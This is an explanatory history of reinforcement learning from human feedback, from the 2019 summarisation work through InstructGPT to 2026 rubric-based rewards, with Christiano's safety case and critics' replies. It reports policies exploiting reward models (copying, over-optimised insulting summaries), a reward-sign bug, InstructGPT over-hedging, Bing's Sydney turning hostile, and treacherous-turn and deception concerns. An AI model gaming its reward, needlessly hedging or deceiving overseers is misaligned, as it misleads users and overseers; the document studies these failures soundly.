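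Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They told labellers to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but not to penalize copying. Untuned GPT-2 sometimes copied, and the copied summaries were true. Labellers chose those summaries, so training made copying more common. The other models paraphrased more but often swapped names or merged sentences into false statements. On this account the labels were sensible, and the policy learned to write dull but accurate summaries.

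But this doesn't explain why labellers rejected the human references, which the researchers thought were accurate and better at conveying the main point. Their other explanation is that labellers had found a shortcut, because checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper, described this shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it."

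The agreement figures give this second explanation some support. Two people choosing at random from four answers would agree 25% of the time. For Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time and two labellers 46%, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time. Labellers would be expected to agree more with each other than with the researchers if they shared a rule of their own. The pattern was reversed for happy text, where copying was not an issue. Two labellers agreed 38% of the time there, and a researcher and a labeller 44%. The margins of error are up to 5 points, so these differences are suggestive at best.

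The reference summaries were also not always good. One of the Reddit summaries that the policy had to beat reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeller who prefers three sentences copied from the post to a summary like that isn't necessarily being lazy.

Whatever the mix of causes, this failure differs from the loopholes in the frozen Atari reward models. The reward model had learned the labellers' choices well, and the policy did what those choices rewarded. The failure resembles the simulated hand of 2017 that only appeared to grasp an object. More labels from the same people under the same instructions would have confirmed the habit, as would an evaluation by them. The researchers called such an evaluation "perilous" for this reason and printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

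Supervised fine-tuning followed by human feedback produced the paper's best model by ROUGE on both sources, and human feedback alone scored worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. Yet labellers preferred the copying policy to the combined one 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news. The combined model's summaries were more like a person's but much less often true, so neither ROUGE nor the labellers' preferences establish which model was better.

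### A flipped sign

One training run went wrong, and people still retell it as a cautionary tale, for example in Writer's video script *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*. While reorganising the code for the happy-text task, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text. The reward includes the penalty for moving away from natural language, so reversing the whole reward would reward the policy for doing so. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, and the two flips apparently cancelled out for that term. The policy was therefore trained to get the lowest possible score from the reward model while still writing fluent English.

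The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even in a cheerful passage. The reward model had learned this, so explicit text got some of the lowest scores. The policy soon wrote only explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

In the formula for the best policy, the bug replaced exp(r/β) with exp(−r/β). The KL penalty still worked as intended, but it keeps text natural whether or not the text is good. As a result, the model produced fluent output of the worst kind instead of harmless gibberish. The researchers suggested a safeguard like the one in Toyota's factories, where a worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Labellers could have a similar way to halt training, since they may see bad outputs long before the researchers do.

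### From continuous labelling to batches

Like the 2017 team, Ziegler and colleagues at first believed that labelling had to continue while the policy trained. For the summaries, they always kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with labellers and paused training whenever labels fell behind schedule. They retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from GPT-2 and using all the labels collected so far.

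They compared this with collecting all 60,000 labels at the start, on outputs of the untuned model. Labellers preferred the policy with continuous labelling for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. There was no difference on the style tasks. The advantage on summaries is uncertain, because each result comes from a single training run and runs varied a lot. On Reddit posts, for instance, the policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60% of cases.

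In the 2017 experiments, collecting all labels in advance produced policies that played endless rallies in Pong. Doing so probably caused less trouble with text because the policy started out competent and the KL penalty kept it near the outputs that labellers had already seen. An Atari policy starts by acting at random, so it must move far from its early behaviour to learn anything.

Continuous labelling was also difficult to run. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training could break the whole system, and the team could often debug one part only by switching the others off. The fast pace hurt label quality too. Scale AI, the company hired to do the labelling, had to return each judgement within about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI. It tested its freelancers by mixing in questions that trusted labellers had already agreed on, but by the time it identified a poor labeller,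 the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The test questions also came from untuned GPT-2, so they became easier to recognise as the policy changed.

Ziegler and colleagues therefore proposed working in batches. A team collects a large set of labels, trains the reward model, freezes it, trains the policy, and then collects labels on the new policy's outputs. Labellers still see what the policy has learned, but later, and the researchers have time to check the labels before training on them.

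### Stiennon et al., 2020: better labels and a measured decline

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put this plan into practice on Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 comparisons, close to the earlier number of judgements, but labellers now chose between two summaries instead of four. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary, which removed one reason to hurry. The researchers trained the labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls with them, and kept checking how often the labellers agreed with the researchers.

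In 2020, labellers and researchers agreed 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because with two options, chance alone gives 50% agreement. A rough correction is to calculate how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement each figure covers. For two researchers, this was 48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020, so the task had become no clearer. For a researcher and a labeller, it rose from 17% to 54%, so the labellers had come to apply the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers did.

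The models were also larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Human feedback training started from a model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on the Reddit reference summaries, and the KL penalty was measured against that same model. The penalty therefore pulled the policy towards text that looked like a summary, which probably helped to prevent wholesale copying. The main summary policies in 2019 had started from GPT-2 without this fine-tuning.

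Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human references 61% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model's 70% of the time. The figure was 43% for a 12-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning. The 70% result was partly due to length, because labellers liked longer summaries and the policy learned to write the longest it was allowed. After correcting for length, OpenAI estimated the figure at 65%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although its human feedback had come entirely from Reddit. Labellers rated these summaries above the human references after a correction for length.

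These results are much more believable than the 96% figure from 2019. But labellers gave the model's Reddit summaries a perfect overall score only 45% of the time, and some summaries were inaccurate. OpenAI also didn't test whether spending the same money on well-written example summaries for supervised fine-tuning would have helped as much.

The new labellers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human reference. Stiennon and colleagues examined the cases where the gap was largest and found that this preference was often justified. Many of the references left out a key fact, apparently because their writers assumed the reader had seen the headline, and some included information that wasn't in the article. The 2019 labellers may therefore have been partly right about the news summaries, even if they also used a shortcut.

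The 2020 paper also measured over-optimisation in text directly. In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues had found loopholes in a frozen reward model by checking it against the game's own score. Summaries have no such score, so Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the references. Quality rose with the reward model's score at first, then levelled off and fell as the score kept rising, until the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less. The best summaries scored near the 99th percentile of the human references, so the decline began roughly at the point above which there were few good human examples.

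One post came from a 28-year-old man who wondered whether he was too old to start gymnastics. A moderately trained policy summarised it sensibly, while an over-optimised one produced a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and went on to insult him.

A weak penalty is risky because lowering β gives more weight to everything the reward model has learned, including its mistakes. According to the formula for the best policy, if the reward model overrates a summary by 1, the best policy makes that summary too common by a factor of exp(1/β). This factor is about 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

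A stronger penalty may not solve this, though. Gao and colleagues later measured scaling laws for over-optimisation and, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), found that at a given KL divergence the penalty raised the reward model's score without improving true quality. Stopping training early may protect quality just as well. When the team optimised for ROUGE instead of the reward model, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level, so a learned reward was still the better target despite its flaws.

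Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later confirmed the main results by rebuilding the whole process with openly available models, which required working out more than 20 implementation details. Like OpenAI, they found that the gains grew with model size. Their models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

The 2020 project succeeded largely by getting labellers to judge summaries as the researchers did, which makes sense when nearly everyone can agree on what a good summary is. OpenAI warned that this approach would not be appropriate for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour. For those tasks, it recommended that people from the groups affected by the technology help define good behaviour and work as labellers.

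## Ouyang et al., 2022: one assistant for many instructions

Whereas the models of 2020 did one job, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to train a model for almost anything a customer might type. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2. GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories, while the trained model, InstructGPT, wrote the story.

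Most of the method came from earlier OpenAI work. The team took the Bradley-Terry fit from 2017, PPO and the KL penalty from 2019, and the supervised starting point and close contact with labellers from 2020. The range of tasks and the use of prompts from real customers were new. The team also changed how labellers compared answers and added a term to the training objective.

### Prompts from customers

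GPT-3's users rarely wrote plain instructions, so labellers had to invent the first ones. Some were arbitrary tasks, and others were based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. OpenAI trained an early version of InstructGPT on labellers' answers and released it for testing in early 2021. Customers tried it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on their prompts. The researchers removed personal information, kept at most about 200 prompts per customer, and never used the same customer's prompts for both training and testing.

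About 46% of these prompts were requests to write something, 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for ideas. Summarization, the main task of the 2019 and 2020 papers, made up 4%.

| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
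| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In the first stage, GPT-3 learned to imitate the labellers' answers over 16 passes through the data. After the first pass it got worse at predicting unseen example answers, but further passes improved its reward-model scores and people's ratings. Predicting a particular good answer word for word is apparently a poor test of whether a model can write good answers.

In the second stage, the team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for all three policy sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters). A reward model with 175 billion parameters might have predicted the labels better, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed far more compute.

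In the third stage, the policy generated 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt, and PPO adjusted the policy to raise their scores. PPO compares each answer's score with an expected score, which a second network, the value function, learns to predict. The value function started as a copy of the reward model.

The team could have repeated the last two stages with fresh labels on the new policy's answers. In practice, most comparisons used answers from supervised models, and only some used answers from PPO policies. Labelling during training had been the most important part of the 2017 method, but here it played a small role.

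### Ranking several answers

In 2019, labellers picked the best of four answers, which shows only that the winner beats each of the other three. A full ranking of four answers gives six comparisons, and a ranking of K answers gives K(K−1)/2. A labeller who ranks nine answers reads the prompt and each answer once and produces 36 comparisons. Judging those pairs separately would mean reading 72 answers. With 33,207 prompts and four to nine answers ranked for each, the rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties.

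These pairs carry less information than their number suggests. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the comparison of A with C adds no information. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent choices could carry. Labellers who rank answers also can't express a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which the Bradley-Terry model excludes.

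The overlap between pairs caused a problem in training. At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each of nine answers appears in eight pairs, so the network was effectively seeing the same answer up to eight times. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single update, with this penalty for each prompt:

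penalty = −[2 / (K(K−1))] × sum over all pairs of ln P(the labeller's choice)

P is the Bradley-Terry probability. The network now scores each answer once, and the algorithm calculates all 36 penalties from those nine scores. This change saved computation and made the reward model better at predicting new comparisons. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as one with four.

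Labellers never compared answers to different prompts, so their comparisons can't determine whether the reward model should score a good poem higher than a good translation. The value function reduces this problem because it can learn what reward to expect for each prompt, and PPO uses the difference between the actual and expected reward.

### Three terms in the objective

The full objective for the policy π is

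average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

In the first average, x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's answer, r is the reward model's score and ρ is the supervised model, which serves as the reference model. In the second, z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data.

The first part is the modified reward from 2019. Raising r makes answers more like those that labellers ranked highly, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. Labellers rated the answers poorly when β was 0 or 2.

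A β of 0.02 makes the penalty weak. If an answer becomes a thousand times as likely as it was under the supervised model, the penalty is only 0.14. In the policy that maximizes this part of the objective, an answer that the reward model overrates by 1 would be too common by a factor of exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. The trained policy was probably nowhere near that optimum, so stopping after 256,000 answers must also have limited how far it moved from the supervised model.

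The pretraining term rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary text from the web and other pretraining sources. Policies trained without it got worse at several standard language tests, an example of what the team calls an "alignment tax". They worried that such losses would give developers a reason to use unaligned models. Training used eight pretraining texts for every answer, with γ set to 27.8.

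A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well. The researchers raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, and measured the penalty against the original GPT-3, but the test scores still didn't fully recover and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts. If customers rarely write in French, the policy can get worse at French with little penalty.

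The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choosing a plausible continuation | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0: questions about a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: reasoning about numbers in a passage | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
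| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The pretraining term recovered about three quarters of the performance lost on SQuAD and two thirds of that lost on translation, but very little on DROP, where supervised fine-tuning alone had lowered the score nearly as much as PPO had. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the final model scored 33.3 on DROP, against 35.3 for GPT-3, so it had apparently kept most of the skill but depended more on examples to use it.

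The whole procedure took far less computation than pretraining. Training the largest policy with PPO and the pretraining term took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

### What improved and what didn't

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prefix with examples to make it follow instructions. Two members of the team had competed to write the best prefix, with an hour each, and the winner was decided by the reward model's scores.

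The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and short questions, but these made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

Accuracy improved as well. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of answers and GPT-3 in 41%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The smallest InstructGPT, however, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

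Bias hardly changed between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. One test, Winogender, uses pairs of sentences, such as one that calls a mechanic "he" and one that calls the mechanic "she". The researchers measured how evenly a model divided its probability between the two, where 1 means no preference. GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT divided its probability less evenly, scoring 0.696. The researchers thought it might just be more certain of its answers, whether or not they followed a stereotype.

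InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, and about the same amount without that instruction. When the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's because it followed instructions better. Labellers had put helpfulness to the user first during training, but the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so they judged the model by a standard it hadn't been trained to meet.

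Other faults came from the labelling. When InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict it. The team had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT listed several theories. The training data contained few questions with false premises, so the model had little chance to learn to reject them.

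### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT's behaviour reflects the preferences of the labellers, the researchers and OpenAI's customers. They don't claim to have aligned it with human values in general.

The labellers were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The researchers screened applicants by testing how often they agreed with the researchers on flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with 75% agreement as a rough threshold. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, so their own preferences influenced the data at several points.

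Customers determined which tasks the model learned. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. Labellers saw only the prompt and had to guess what its writer wanted. A business's wishes can also differ from those of its users, for example if it wants them to spend as much time as possible on its site.

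Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as researchers had agreed about summaries in 2020. This is fairly high given how much more varied the tasks were. But usually only one person judged each set of answers, so the data rarely show where labellers would have disagreed. A reward model fitted to such data pools the labellers' views, a practice that has drawn wider criticism.

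To check that InstructGPT hadn't just learned the habits of its own labellers, the researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers. The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy.

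The preferences therefore carry over to other contractors. The test is much weaker evidence that they carry over to anyone else, because the second group came from the same hiring companies and judged work for the same client.

### Language-model training in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI described RLHF as crucial to the success of the first ChatGPT, but many other developers doubted they needed it, and a common view in 2023 was that supervised fine-tuning was enough. Lambert thinks the companies that adopted RLHF early came out ahead, while many open projects couldn't afford the $100,000 to $1 million for the data. By 2025 he described preference training as one of three parts of post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining. The others are supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

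This newer kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests, so no labeller has to compare outputs. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call this approach the method of choice for training language models to reason.

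Developers often combine it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value function. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the correct ones score 1.73 after this calculation and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are correct, every answer scores 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

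Most of what InstructGPT's customers wanted has no such check. One substitute is AI feedback, in which a language model judges the answers. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model used written principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, and a reward model learned from those choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

Another substitute is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the sum of their weights divided by the sum of the positive weights in the rubric. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives a weight of 5 to advising emergency care, 3 to asking about current medicines and −4 to suggesting a dangerous dose. An answer that advises emergency care but also suggests the dangerous dose gets a reward of (5 − 4)/(5 + 3), or 0.125.

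Plesner and colleagues tested how good the judge has to be, using medical, legal and financial questions. They measured how often each judge's verdicts agreed with those of much stronger models. On hard medical questions, the open model Gemma 4 26B and the small model Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement score, 0.76. Qwen3 8B did very well after training with Gemma as its judge, but fell below its untrained level after training with Qwen3 8B as the judge. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a policy will learn from it.

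People had very little part in this experiment. Language models supplied the rewards during training and graded the final results. Two human experts checked 50 verdicts from one of the final graders and found no errors, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it has dropped the kind of reward model that Ouyang's team used. Instead, the policy itself judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this method performs better with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The company trains separate specialist models with GRPO, then combines their skills in one model by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate others.

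Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution. Paid workers still contribute through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The card doesn't give the number of preferences they supply, so readers can't tell how much weight human comparisons have relative to the constitution and other sources.

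Some recent research uses comparisons to train models that write the rubrics. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric, another uses it to judge two answers, and both learn from whether the judgment matches a recorded preference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to long research reports. The rubric writer receives rewards when its rubric scores the report people preferred above the one they rejected, when it uses the right format, and when another language model rates the rubric highly. The rubrics then supply the reward for the policy that writes the reports, so human comparisons affect that policy only through the rubrics.

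## Why safety researchers built the method and how they judge its spread

Many of the people behind the 2017 paper worked on AI safety, and better chatbots were not their main aim. Christiano and colleagues wrote in the introduction that goals are hard to write down, and that this difficulty underlies the worry that powerful systems will pursue objectives that differ from human values. They thought that successfully communicating people's real goals to a machine would be a significant step towards addressing that worry.

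Christiano (2023) gives the fullest account of the motives in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thinks the simplest plausible strategy for alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) is to have people rate a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train the system towards the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties and perhaps not to work at all, partly because consequences are hard to judge. A system might also behave well in training and later do great harm too quickly for anyone to correct it, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn.

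Before 2017, however, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to rejected the strategy simply because human judgements cost too much, so they had little interest in the deeper problems. The remedies he had in mind also needed expensive judgements. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI system, a new system learns to match the answers, and the cycle repeats. Christiano worked on RLHF to show that learning from such judgements was practical, so that work on the remedies could start.

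### The people and where they went

Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, according to Filan (2021), and started full time at OpenAI the same year. He considered using only simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make a more convincing demonstration. He wanted to move to language models quickly. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with OpenAI's Alec Radford on an older kind of network, but it didn't look good enough to scale up.

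Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, planned to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. His team produced the 2019 work on text. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team wrote the 2020 paper on summaries. Christiano thought this paper brought the method close to production quality. Ryan Lowe then led the work to apply RLHF to OpenAI's products, and that work became InstructGPT.

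Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper at DeepMind, took over Christiano's team at OpenAI. In 2024 Leike moved to Anthropic, which Amodei had co-founded in 2021. According to Christiano and Wiblin, Christiano headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

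### The 2023 defence

By January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, some safety researchers thought RLHF had done more harm than good. Christiano replied that he stood by his reasons for the work.

Christiano argued that work on RLHF was useful because it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has implemented the basic solution. In his view, people learn more about how RLHF will eventually fail by building it and watching than by arguing about it. He also thought that much of the earlier alignment research addressed problems RLHF already solves, and was necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of feedback. Finding out whether it did would show which research to drop. Debate and similar proposals use the same components, so engineering experience with one helps with the others. Christiano thought people could build complicated things in small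 steps, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, often dismissed such plans as too complicated.

Christiano then answered four arguments about harm. The most common was that RLHF brings dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. He thought it added little to profits at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that as it became more valuable, other people would be more certain to develop it. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would leave the abilities of existing models partly hidden, making later progress more abrupt. He compared avoiding it to lobbying against tax reform to keep taxes painful so that voters turn against them. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

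Another argument against RLHF was that it hides problems, since it removes behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that looks fine but isn't. Christiano answered that researchers could still study what goes wrong by training models without RLHF or with deliberately weak supervision. He also argued that without RLHF, developers would have hidden the same symptoms with cruder methods. He thought the claim that RLHF is less safe than imitation was probably false for equally useful models, though he was uncertain.

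The last argument was that the approach cannot work, so a first step along it is worthless. He accepted that this, if true, would remove most of the benefits. But he thought the existing arguments could only make deceptive behaviour in trained models plausible, and couldn't justify 90% confidence in it rather than 50%.

Christiano wrote that improving or studying RLHF is not automatically alignment research, or even good on balance, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He was most interested in rare but disastrous errors, questions whose answers people can't easily judge, and models that seem to have information they don't report. By this standard, training a model to write more pleasing summaries is not in itself progress on alignment.

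In the discussion under the post, he admitted that he had expected debate and related methods to start working with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and that he had underestimated the scale needed by a factor of about 100. Most follow-up work began to succeed only with models beyond GPT-3. This weakens his first claim, because safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on ideas that suit smaller models. He found this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

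### ChatGPT and the question of who else would have built it

The main critic in the discussion was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. He argued that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In his estimate, most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, and ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the effect of roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

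Christiano thought the figure was far too high, but part of the disagreement was about definitions. Habryka put total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was willing to accept that. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought this money was aimed more directly at general intelligence than most AI spending. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. Both were guessing, without much data.

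They also disagreed about what made ChatGPT successful. Christiano credited the chat format, the easy access and the public's surprise at how good language models had become. He thought supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and cited two earlier models as evidence. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with PPO and a reward model. In the comparisons he had seen, the difference between them was real but modest.

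Habryka replied that a company also needs to stop a chatbot from saying outrageous things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier ones. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became an example in February 2023 when it turned hostile to users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka called Sydney "economically unviable". Another commenter objected that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may have just trained it badly.

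Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the two OpenAI models may have differed in their pretraining data and the account of Sydney's training was a guess. In a better test, researchers would train two copies of one pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning alone and the other with RLHF as well, and offer both through the same interface to a large public that includes people trying to provoke them. The researchers would then compare how many users come back and how often each copy's output embarrasses its maker. The InstructGPT evaluations came closest to this test, but they relied mainly on ordinary customer prompts.

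Even if RLHF was essential, somebody else might have developed it soon afterwards. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. He wanted an example from a team with no connection to Christiano. Anthropic didn't count, since many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF in 2022, but the company had co-written the 2017 paper and by then employed Irving.

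The earlier history gives Christiano some support, because Akrour's and Wilson's groups had most of the loop by 2012. The strongest evidence for Habryka's view is that Google fell behind despite having capable language models. The Canadian technology site BetaKit reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in October 2026 that RLHF made the public release of chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. If he is right, the method was valuable in 2022 and a well-equipped rival had not yet put it to the same use. Most developers adopted it later, so it would probably have come anyway, but perhaps not within weeks. Records of what Google and others were planning before ChatGPT would help show how long it would have taken.

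Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either achieved nothing, because others would have built RLHF anyway, or sped up dangerous AI, because they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most research only makes things happen sooner, and that this matters. But the harm also consists of things happening sooner, so what safety researchers gained from having RLHF early, which is less given his admission about debate, has to be compared with the time that everyone lost.

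The loss may also be larger than the effect of ChatGPT. Amodei has said that OpenAI scaled up its language models only because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Christiano thought the better argument for harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models at all, and he considered RLHF a separate matter, but the two are hard to separate if Amodei remembers correctly.

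### Premises borrowed from other fields

Lambert and colleagues argue that researchers built RLHF by combining ideas from control theory, economics and philosophy without checking whether the premises of each still hold for language. This objection would apply even if RLHF had not sped anything up.

RLHF's optimisation methods come from control theory, where an engineer can usually define success, for example as completing a movement with the least energy. An optimal solution then exists, at least in principle. Reinforcement learning took the word "reward" from the study of animal learning, and it assumes that the reward signal is stable. RLHF fits a score to people's preferences and treats it as if it were an engineer's measure of success, even though those preferences can change with time, context or even the layout of the screen.

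John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average value of some number. This seems to justify using a single reward score, but the theorem concerns one consistent agent, whereas a reward model combines many labellers whose preferences may shift during a long session. Kenneth Arrow showed that no way of combining several people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. John Harsanyi avoided this problem by assuming that one person's satisfaction can be measured against another's. Lambert and colleagues note that economists dispute this assumption, while RLHF developers combine the labels without resolving the dispute.

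The safety researchers had deliberately left the choice of values open. In a 2018 research plan, Leike and colleagues described learning from feedback as neutral between ethical theories, users' preferences and legal systems, given enough feedback. This neutrality is an advantage in a general method for communicating goals. Lambert and colleagues reply that anyone who builds a product with the method must then say whose preferences the product contains and how they are weighed.

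Lambert and colleagues' argument is historical and conceptual, and it doesn't show that a failed premise damaged any particular model. The results on summarization and instruction following suggest that a method can work well without a mathematical proof that it will, but developers then have to check the results separately. When Lambert and colleagues wrote, companies rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, so outsiders could not check the results.

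### Christiano in 2026

Christiano has become much more worried about systems pursuing the score itself. He told BetaKit and other media in October 2026 that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point". He expects people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to assess other ones. Several groups are working on alternatives, but he said it was unclear which would succeed. He put his own centre's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

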